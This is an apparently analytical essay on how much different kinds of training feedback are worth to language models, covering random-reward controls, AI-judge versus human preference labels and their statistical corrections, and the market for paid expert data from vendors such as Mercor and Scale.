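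Memorization can't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found them on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. One version was saved at the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other shortly after it began a further stage with more specialized data. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When trained on the later version's answers, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. What a model has already learned therefore affects how much it can gain from uninformative feedback.

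Some individual runs gained far more than the average, and one took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%. But a developer can identify the best run only by testing the runs against correct answers, so choosing it adds information the rewards didn't contain. The averages are therefore a better guide to what random rewards can do alone.

### A control with uninformative feedback

A higher score is evidence that feedback was informative only if the same training with uninformative feedback produces a smaller gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random rewards on MATH-500, and this difference is a much better estimate of the labels' value than the full gain of 29.1 points. By the same standard, the single training problem added 4.6 points. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME25, whose questions postdate all the models in the experiment, while the other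 rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

The control has to use the same model, training method and test as the main experiment. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different algorithm and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% reached with correct rewards. This result alone could mean either that the model tolerates noise well or that it hardly needs the rewards. But when the study reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which left no information in them, the model learned nothing, so the rewards did matter in that setting. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

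A developer can create the control for preference data by reversing each label with probability one half. When Gao and colleagues did this in their DPO experiments, training made the model worse, so the gains at lower flip rates must have come from information in the labels. The control requires extra training runs but no new labels, and computing costs far less than annotation for models of this size.

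## If AI labels match human labels, is feedback still scarce?

A judge model can label a preference pair for about a cent, while a crowd worker costs about a dollar. If the two kinds of label are equally good, developers can get as many as they want, and quantity no longer limits progress. Policies trained on AI labels have often done as well as policies trained on human labels. This is weaker evidence that feedback is no longer scarce if the human labels were poor, or if the judge's mistakes don't cancel out as its labels accumulate.

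### How a judge model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then a text and the two candidate answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers take the probability that the model assigns to each and rescale the two to add up to 1. They train the reward model on these probabilities because a result of 0.55 shows that the pair was close, while a bare choice would not. They can also ask the model to explain which answer is better, add the explanation to the prompt, and then ask for the choice.

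The order of the answers influences judge models, especially small ones. The researchers therefore query the judge twice, once with each order, and average the results. Suppose Answer A deserves a score of 0.55, but the judge adds 0.15 to whichever answer comes first. A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, and the average is 0.55.

Developers can offset a labeler's position bias by showing it each pair of answers in both orders, so that the bias favors each answer once. Swapping doesn't offset a preference for long answers, because changing the order doesn't change their length.

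### AI feedback against human feedback

In 2022, Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, but did not compare the two. Lee and colleagues compared them in work that first appeared in 2023, using existing preference datasets for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a policy from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and human evaluators judged the policies' answers.

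| Result according to human evaluators | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the policy trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither had a clear advantage. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two was no better than using human labels alone, although the researchers think other ways of combining them might help.

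Both reward models learned from the same pairs, so the experiment comes close to changing only the labels. But the match was in the final win rate, and two sets of labels can differ a good deal and still produce equally good policies. Training tolerates many random errors, as Gao and colleagues found with DPO. The human standard was also fairly low. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowd workers who labeled the dialogue data, and on news summaries, judge models have agreed with experts more than crowd workers did. The policies were small, too. Most adults can judge a summary of a Reddit post, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge model could replace a doctor or an engineer.

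The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labeled the summaries itself, evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by probability:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

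With the same small judge, this raised the figure for summaries from 68% to 74%. A judge can also rate the current policy's answers at every step, so the comparisons don't go out of date as the policy improves. Human annotators could hardly do this on any budget.

### A better critic or a better teacher

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) questioned what AI feedback adds. At the time, open models were often trained first on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from GPT-4. Because GPT-4 was the stronger model, the second step might have helped only by making up for weaker demonstrations in the first.

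One experiment trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of prompts. One version of each model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. Another version imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. Compared with imitating GPT-3.5 alone, adding GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points for every base model except the 7-billion-parameter Llama. But imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as the two-step method for all of them. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing.

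The test should have favoured training on preferences, because the same model, using the same prompt, provided the preferences and judged the final answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a policy can't learn much from comparisons between answers that are all mediocre. They illustrate this with a simulated problem with 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student earned a higher reward by imitating 500,000 of the teacher's answers than by learning from 500,000 correct comparisons between its own.

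The base model affected the win rate more than which model's answers were in the pairs. Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% with pairs built from Llama's. Llama-7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

The same explanation may apply to some of the gains Lee and colleagues found. Their SFT model for summaries was trained on summaries by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI feedback to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. Better demonstrations might have produced much of the same improvement.

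Unlike most people, a language model can do more work comparing answers than writing them, because a judge has to read both answers and often writes out its reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the costs for the synthetic helpfulness dataset by multiplying their models' token counts by a commercial provider's list prices, using the price of a similar-sized model for the one that wrote the answers. At these prices, generating all the conversations and answers, including those they later discarded, would cost $15.56, and having a larger model judge each pair 32 times would cost $1,052.67. Judging each pair once would cost about $33, still about twice the cost of generating the data.

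A developer with access to a much stronger model should therefore consider buying demonstrations from it first, but this isn't possible for a developer training the strongest model available. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people can often recognize a better answer than they would write, as Meta found with Llama 2.

### A very small model as the annotator

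In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used DPO to train a labeler with only 125 million parameters on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowd-labeled dataset. The labeler then labeled the remaining pairs by comparing the implicit reward it gave each response. Tao and Li trained models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on either these labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model scored the models trained on AI labels about as high as those trained on human labels, or higher. Neither kind of model clearly won when GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts.

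The small model agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. The researchers split its labels by whether they matched the human ones and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each part.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gain in reward score over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All of the small model's labels | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only those that agreed with the human label | 100% | 2.56 |
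| Only those that contradicted it | 0% | 1.79 |

Labels that always contradicted the human choice produced more than two thirds of the full gain. The gains are relative to a base model with no fine-tuning, and every version first went through SFT on the answers its labels preferred. A base model can learn to reply like an assistant from either answer in a pair, so much of the 1.79 gain may have little to do with the labels. Training a version on random labels would show how much. Tao and Li do report, however, that the small model's errors behaved differently from random noise.

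The human labels were also far from perfect. Where the two disagreed, the separate reward model sided with the small model 44.3% of the time and with the human annotator 55.7%. If its verdicts are correct, the human labels were more accurate overall by only

39.4% × (55.7% − 44.3%) = 4.5 percentage points

It is not very surprising that such a small difference had no visible effect on the trained models.

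The small model was trained on human labels, and its own labels worked nearly as well as human ones even when people had labeled only a sixteenth of the data, or about 6,000 pairs. GPT-4, working from written instructions alone, was a worse labeler for the same student model. The small model's cheap labels thus extended a few thousand human judgments to many more pairs. Similarly, when the Skywork project used only language models for checking, its reward model improved by just 0.1 points.

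### The same agreement, different mistakes

On some specialist tasks, judge models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law tasks with rubrics by 182 professionals. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three judge models decided whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each rubric criterion. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. The judges' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a second measure, the experts agreed with each other slightly more than any of the judges agreed with them.

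The rubrics made the judges' task easier. Each criterion had to be a yes-or-no question about one aspect of the answer and include all the information needed to decide it. A tax lawyer had already worked out which provisions mattered, so the judge only had to check whether the answer covered them. The result supports using models to apply expert criteria, but provides little evidence of how well they would judge answers without those criteria.

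Agreement on open-ended comparisons is lower and harder to measure. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues checked the model that graded their results against 50 comparisons per task that two of the researchers had labeled.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

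With 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by more than 10 points. The judge agrees with each person roughly as often as the people agree with each other, but the data can't support a more precise claim.

AI labels could match human labels on this measure and still be less useful. Suppose two experts are each right on 80% of pairs and make unrelated mistakes. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. An AI judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, also agrees with each of them on 68%. A majority vote of three such experts is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. But if the judge makes the same mistakes each time it labels the pairs, the majority of its labels is still wrong on 20% of pairs, however many labels are collected.

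The same problem arises across different pairs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three known biases of judge models: they favour longer answers, answers in first place, and answers from models like themselves. A judge brings the same biases to every pair it labels. A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this costs. If the errors of any two labels from one source have a correlation of ρ, then n labels from that source are worth only

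n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent labels for estimating an average. Suppose the correlation is just 0.01. Then 98,000 labels from one judge are worth about 100 independent labels, and no number of further labels can raise that above 100. If 100 people instead provide 980 labels each, and each person has their own unrelated bias, the same 98,000 labels are worth about 9,100. People share some biases too, so the real advantage of a large workforce would be smaller. Adding a second judge model helps only to the extent that its biases differ from the first one's.

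### What a fixed budget buys

If errors were random, price would favor AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human helpfulness pair costs nearly 130 times as much as a synthetic one. By the exchange rate for random errors, 130 AI labels are worth more than one perfect human label as long as the AI labels are wrong less than 45.6% of the time.

Their experiment tests this with whole datasets. For the synthetic helpfulness data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model played users with randomly chosen personas, such as people in particular jobs, and wrote conversations of one to three turns. It then wrote two candidate answers to the last message, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between them. For the summaries, the Llama-based model wrote Reddit-style posts and two summaries of each. The human data came from existing datasets, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 for helpfulness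 and a 2020 OpenAI collection for summaries. The team trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each kind of data, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. To evaluate the trained models, gpt-oss-20b compared their answers to 2,048 prompts with reference answers.

Synthetic and human data both had budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also had a $13,000 budget. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came in the first few hundred dollars. The human data in HelpSteer3 barely changed the models' helpfulness until the $13,000 budget, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data; Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best with synthetic data.

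More synthetic data sometimes made models worse. When the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using unfinished answers as a warning sign because they are easy to check for.

The synthetic labels could have been much cheaper still, because a single vote usually matched the majority of 32. Using one vote would have cut the price of a helpfulness pair to about a twentieth of a cent, so $1,000 would have bought about two million pairs. But the gains had already flattened out with far fewer pairs, so the number of labels no longer limited the models.

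The results for human data depended heavily on its source. Training on Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. The team restricted the dataset to four question-and-answer forums and kept only pairs with a large difference in score, but this did not solve the problem. They mainly blame the votes, since Reddit users also reward humour and visibility. The comments may be at fault too. When Lee and colleagues tried this dataset, neither the human nor the AI labels meaningfully improved their policies after they adjusted for length, so replacing the votes was not enough.

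The price of $1.30 per human pair is an estimate based on an Anthropic project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for around 40,000 samples. Any price from $1.00 to $1.60 leads to the same conclusions. The age of the human data is a bigger concern. The human-labeled summaries date from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Because SFT teaches a model to imitate the summaries it is trained on, part of the synthetic advantage on summaries may come from better answers. Paying people to label the synthetic pairs would separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the labels, but the experiment did not include that.

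Mixing the two sources did not help either. The team tried spending between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. For Llama on summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, worse than either source alone. On helpfulness, 95% of the budget buys 9,500 human pairs, but synthetic pairs cost so much less that the remaining $650 buys about 64,000 of them. The human labels are then a small minority of the training data, and the training method doesn't treat them as more trustworthy.

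### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can do more if their job is to measure the judge's errors. People label a random sample of the pairs that the judge has also labeled, and the developer subtracts the average difference:

corrected average = judge's average on all pairs − (judge's average − human average, on the sample)

Suppose the shorter answer is better in 55% of pairs, and the developer wants to estimate this share. The judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the shorter answer in 47%. People label 1,000 of those pairs and pick the shorter answer in 56%, while the judge picks it in 48.5% of the same 1,000. The judge is 7.5 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 47% plus 7.5 points, or 54.5%. The human labels alone would have given 56%, because the sample happened to contain a slightly larger share of pairs in which the shorter answer is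 better. The judge also picked the shorter answer more often in the sample than in the full set, which is why the corrected estimate is lower.

The judge helps more when it agrees with people more often. If the judge and people disagree on 12% of pairs in this example, the corrected estimate has a typical error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the human labels alone. With the judge, the 1,000 human labels then give the same precision as about 2,100 would without it. If the two disagreed on more than about a quarter of pairs, the correction would add more noise than it removed.

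Giving the judge's labels less weight when they agree less with people avoids that loss. With the best weight, an unlimited supply of AI labels, and labels that split evenly between the two answers, each human label becomes worth

1 / (1 − (2a − 1)²)

ordinary human labels, where a is the share of pairs on which the judge and people agree.

| Agreement between judge and people | Value of one human label with the judge's help |
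|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 |
| 70% | 1.19 |
| 80% | 1.56 |
| 90% | 2.8 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

In the small check by Banerjee and colleagues, the judge agreed with people on 66 to 78% of comparisons. At those rates, even unlimited free AI labels would make an unbiased estimate only as much more precise as collecting 11 to 46% more human labels would. A developer who trusts the judge without correction can gain much more precision, but has no protection against the judge's biases. Human labels therefore remain scarce for unbiased estimates until the judge agrees with people very closely.

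Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO, with the penalty on each pair in place of the label:

corrected loss = average penalty with AI labels − average of (penalty with the AI label − penalty with the human label)

The first average covers all the AI-labeled pairs and the second covers the human-labeled ones. If the two sets contain different kinds of answers, the method reweights the human-labeled pairs. For example, if an answer is twice as likely in the AI-labeled set as in the human-labeled set, its pair gets twice the weight.

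They also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Under their stronger assumptions, and if the developer knows the correct weights, the shortfall is at most on the order of

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n)

where N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of human labels, d is how often the two disagree, and v measures the complexity of the policies under consideration. More AI labels reduce only the first term. The second depends on the human labels, and a judge that disagrees with people half as often halves the number of human labels needed.

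To test the method, the researchers built a different bias into the judge for each of three tasks. The biased judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63 to 67% of pairs. Trusted labels covered 20% of the data. The table gives win rates for plain DPO on the mixed labels, the corrected version, and DPO with only trusted labels.

| Task | The judge's bias | Mixed labels | Corrected | All trusted |
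|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | First position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Answers it finds probable | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. On summaries, it worked about as well with 10% trusted labels (73.4%) as plain DPO did with 30% (72.5%). So it matters both to have a labeled sample and to use it properly, which may partly explain why simply pooling human and AI labels helped so little in the other experiments.

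None of the trusted labels came directly from people. A reward model labeled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku labeled the data for the other two tasks and also judged the results. When a GPT model judged the summaries instead, the gain was 2.2 points rather than 2.8. The experiment shows that a small trusted sample can offset a known kind of bias. But human labels would be less consistent than a single model's, so correcting the bias would probably take more of them.

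### When comparisons are not enough

A developer can also spend human time on feedback that is more informative than a comparison. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate an overall quantity, such as an average, as precisely as possible when two AI models guess the true value for each item. The developer can pay a person to say which guess is closer, or pay more to find out the true value.

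They prove that comparisons can't fully replace true values if the true values contain information that the comparisons lack. As the share of items with a known true value approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. For example, suppose two content moderation models rate the risk of a post at 3 and 5 out of 10, and a moderator says that 5 is closer. The true risk must be above 4, but it could be 5 or 9. If both models underestimate every post, more comparisons will never show by how much.

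Comparisons are still worth buying if they are cheap enough. When the developer chooses items at random, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

price of a true value / price of a comparison > information added by a true value / information added by a comparison

where the information is whatever the label adds to the models' free guesses. If a true value adds five times as much as a comparison, the developer should buy some comparisons once a true value costs more than five times as much.

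Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests, using politeness ratings from people and predictions from two language models. They estimated how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". For the same budget, their mixture of ratings and comparisons gave narrower confidence intervals than spending everything on ratings, and the intervals contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended.

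The proof concerns statistical estimates and doesn't carry over directly to training a language model, where people's preferences may be what a developer wants to learn. But comparisons have a similar weakness in training, because they show which of two answers is better without showing what a good answer would be. That may be why, in experiments by Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, preference pairs did little for mathematics without a few demonstrations first. With human annotators, their results favour a few demonstrations followed by many comparisons. With a stronger model as the annotator, demonstrations can be cheaper and more useful, and the best split may be close to the reverse, with many demonstrations and few comparisons.

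## What does the growth of paid expert data show?

Labels generated by AI cost very little, yet the leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on feedback from engineers, lawyers and other professionals. These developers know best what improves their models, so their spending might show what limits progress. In *Feeding the machine*, a late-2025 feature in The Verge, computer scientist Daniel Kang predicts that the main bottleneck will be getting high-quality human data in each field.

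### From crowd work to professional work

In the early 2010s, developers built large image datasets by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pennies to label photographs. Scale AI later organized hundreds of thousands of people to do similar work, such as drawing boxes around stop signs for self-driving cars. After ChatGPT launched, Scale also supplied many of the human ratings for RLHF. Its main rival, Surge AI, recruited more selectively and paid about $30 an hour. Surge's revenue reportedly passed $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale.

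Demand for professionals grew as developers tried to teach models to program. Early in 2024, Scale asked Mercor, a young recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor soon began selling experts' work directly to AI developers. Turing, a staffing agency, had made a similar change after OpenAI approached it in 2022, and Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, followed in 2025. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

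In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. Rival developers left Scale because they doubted it would stay neutral. Handshake's chief executive said demand tripled overnight. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Scale's former customers accounted for part of the increase. That part would be existing demand that moved between vendors, not new demand.

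Some large customers later returned to Scale, at least in part. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories, as it focused on companies and government agencies.

### Gross and net revenue

According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models.

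Gross revenue includes the 60 to 70% of customer payments that Mercor passes on to its experts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. Mercor therefore kept roughly $180 million to $250 million of the $614 million, before its other costs. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts the gross margin at 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

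Annualized revenue is larger because it multiplies a recent month by twelve. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to its chief executive, Brendan Foody. That implies about $167 million for the month, compared with a monthly average of $102 million for the half-year.

The Information reported that Handshake's gross annualized revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January. *Feeding the machine* puts it at just over $150 million in November 2025. Either Handshake's revenue more than tripled in two months, or the November and January figures count different things. Adding up vendors' gross revenues can count the same money twice, because vendors sometimes hire through one another, as Scale did through Mercor.

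On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Some of the money went to employees for their shares, but the company has not said how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). A valuation reflects what investors expect, and they have misjudged this industry before. Appen, an Australian company that sold crowd labels, was worth more than $4.3 billion in August 2020 and less than $130 million by late 2025.

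### What developers buy

Developers still buy comparisons and demonstrations, and Surge's founder says demand for these older kinds of data keeps increasing. The newer products are rubrics, evaluations and simulated work environments. An evaluation is a set of test tasks that shows where a model fails. Scale sells evaluations partly in the hope that customers will buy training data to fix the weaknesses revealed.

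An environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on a Chinese technology site, gives the example of a manager who writes only that they need help arranging to meet someone in Shanghai next week. The vendor supplies a simulated mailbox, calendar and booking system. The model has to work out from old messages whom the manager wants to see, then find a free time and book the trip. Each action has to change the simulated office as it would a real one, and the vendor's software has to reset everything before the next attempt.

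The vendor must also supply a way to grade the result. A program can check that an email went out, but the model may have sent it to the wrong person or forgotten the attachment. Experts therefore write a rubric, which has 40 or 50 criteria for some tasks and more than 100 for others.

All this takes much more labor than choosing between two answers. Rubric writers told The Verge that a single rubric can easily take ten hours or more. People in the industry say a lab may order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

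Prices are correspondingly high, with vendors in China quoting 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete work session. A work session contains far more information than a crowd worker's preference pair, so the ratio of their prices is weak evidence of which is the better purchase.

### When the work dries up

Contractors often can't tell how long a customer will need them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a writer who lost her marketing work to AI and joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. She never learned who the customer was.

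Josh Dzieza of The Verge spoke to dozens of such workers for a feature. Longreads' summary of it describes jobs designed to extract one profession's expertise before moving on to the next. Workers would see this pattern if marginal returns were falling. But a cancelled project doesn't prove that a model has learned the skill, since the customer may have changed its plans or disliked the data.

A data vendor that has covered one branch of law has to find another, 虎嗅网 reports, because customers won't buy the same material twice and can rework 100,000 examples into 300,000 themselves. The tasks are also getting harder. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at the data vendor Mercor, said that it is no longer enough for an engineer to be good at Python. Mercor now wants to see how the engineer connects different tools inside a customer management system.

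The highest advertised rates are a poor guide to typical earnings. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they received two thirds of its revenue in the first half of 2026, they earned an average of about $525 a week, or little more than an hour's pay at the top rate for lawyers. Most must therefore earn much less per hour or work very few hours.

### From spending to need

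Companies that buy expert data are in a good position to judge its value. Chinese developers now calculate the return on data purchases, compare training runs with and without a dataset, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor. They could buy crowd labels or AI labels for a tiny fraction of the price. Some companies use their own engineers. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes how Meta drafted elite engineers to label data in a unit of 6,500 people, despite open anger among the staff. These choices are fairly strong evidence that some expert feedback provides something cheaper feedback can't.

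The growth of paid expert data is weak evidence that quality is the tighter limit. If a dollar spent on better labels would improve the model more than a dollar spent on extra ones, a developer should shift money toward better labels, and the gain from each further dollar will shrink. A developer that spends its budget perfectly stops shifting money when the last dollar brings the same improvement either way. At that point neither quality nor quantity is the tighter limit, however much the developer spends on each. Its purchases show only how much it values one kind of work relative to another. If it pays a lawyer $400 an hour and a general annotator $30, it must expect the lawyer's last hour of work to be worth about 13 times as much as the annotator's. The lawyer's price also depends on what clients would pay for the same hour, so a high price can reflect a shortage of lawyers as much as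 a great need for their feedback.

Total spending can hide a low marginal return. Suppose 10,000 legal tasks raise a model's score by 20 points and the next 10,000 raise it by 2. The vendor earns the same revenue from both batches, although the second is worth a tenth as much to the customer.

Developers are also buying data in large quantities. An order for 100,000 rubrics is large as well as expensive, and each rubric may cover a situation that the others don't. Mercor estimates that the leading laboratories have obtained only 2 to 5% of the data they need, though it sells such data and so has a reason to think so. Kang's prediction about data in every field also concerns the range of tasks covered. Data on new kinds of tasks can count as more data or as better data, so the spending doesn't clearly show whether quality or quantity limits progress.

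Much of the money goes toward making models more capable at paid work. Software engineering is the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. OpenAI's evaluation GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* offers ready-made training sets related to public benchmarks of coding, web search and expert knowledge. A model that can complete a legal task is more useful to a lawyer, and in that sense better aligned with the lawyer's wishes, but spending on such abilities is weak evidence of whether a lack of feedback is holding back other alignment work, such as work on honesty or on refusing dangerous requests.

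Competition can raise spending too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, citing Forbes, reports that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, and that vendors can offer standardized datasets to several buyers. If a dataset would raise any buyer's benchmark score by two points, each developer has a reason to buy it to keep up, even though none gains an advantage if they all buy it. 虎嗅网 also mentions reports of customers paying for exclusive rights to data and buying questions to climb leaderboards. Such purchases may make business sense without improving the model much.

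### Data and computing

Investors and people in the industry estimated that laboratories spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five companies. The figure is rough and excludes the salaries of engineers who label data for their own employer. A search found no comparable estimate of what the same laboratories spent on computing for training, so the ratio between the two is unknown.

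Even a reliable ratio would need careful interpretation. Suppose performance depends on spending on data, D, and on computing, C, as

V = k × D^a × C^b

where k, a and b are constants. The best way to divide a fixed budget is then D / C = a / b. If a developer divides its budget in this way and spends five times as much on computing as on data, a 1% increase in computing improves the model five times as much as a 1% increase in data. One more dollar, however, brings the same improvement whichever it buys. A small share of the budget therefore doesn't make data unimportant, just as a large total doesn't make it the limit.

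The effects of more training tasks and more computing are also hard to separate in practice. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, all built on the same base model, to post-training and more computing for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires both computing and tasks for the model to practise on, so a developer that expands one will usually need more of the other.

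### The vendors' own trials

Some sellers of expert data have tested its effect directly. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, report that reinforcement learning on 874 expert-labeled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on the APEX-Agents benchmark. Applied Compute, which builds custom AI agents for businesses, did the training. Mercor supplied the tasks and created the benchmark. It also licenses out more than 50,000 training tasks from the same network of experts, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, so it had a strong interest in the result.

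The model was GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters. The benchmark has 480 tasks of the kind that bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers do, each set in a simulated office. Before training, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 3.8% of the tasks (about 18) and met 12.1% of the criteria on average. Nearly doubling the 3.8% means completing at most 18 more tasks. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), the best model at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks. The top score on a later version of the benchmark was 82.4%.

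The two measures can differ widely. In a similar trial by the legal AI company Harvey, described in *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the trained model met 91.3% of the criteria but met all of a task's criteria on only 12.6% of tasks. One would expect roughly this result from tasks with 23 independent criteria, because 0.913^23 is about 0.12.

Mercor's trial used none of the training tasks or simulated offices in its test, and the team compared the gains from training with those from improved prompts. But the team reported no comparison with cheaper tasks, rubrics by non-experts or random rewards, so the trial shows that training on these tasks helped but not how much the expertise contributed. If each rubric took ten hours at $100 an hour, the experts' pay alone came to $874,000, enough for about 670,000 crowd comparisons at $1.30 each. To test whether the expert data was worth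 the money, the team would also have to train the same model on those comparisons.

The untrained model, which serves as the baseline, may not be free of expert data either. According to EconoTimes, SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to GLM's developer and that these environments played a major role in improving GLM 4.6.

Foody and colleagues also argue that more data would bring further gains, because the score rose almost in a straight line during training. Training made only one pass through the tasks, so every step brought both new tasks and another update to the model. Training for two passes on half the tasks would help to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates.

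A February follow-up, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), used almost 2,000 tasks to move a model from 17th to 4th place on the benchmark. It started from a newer model, GLM-4.7, so comparing it with the January study doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tasks. According to a footnote, the team also tested the base and trained models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes along its actions. The base model's harness often improves performance, so the difference may have worked against the trained model. Harnesses can have a large effect. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), repairing the harness raised a smaller model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% with no training, about as much as one pass of training would have added without the repairs.

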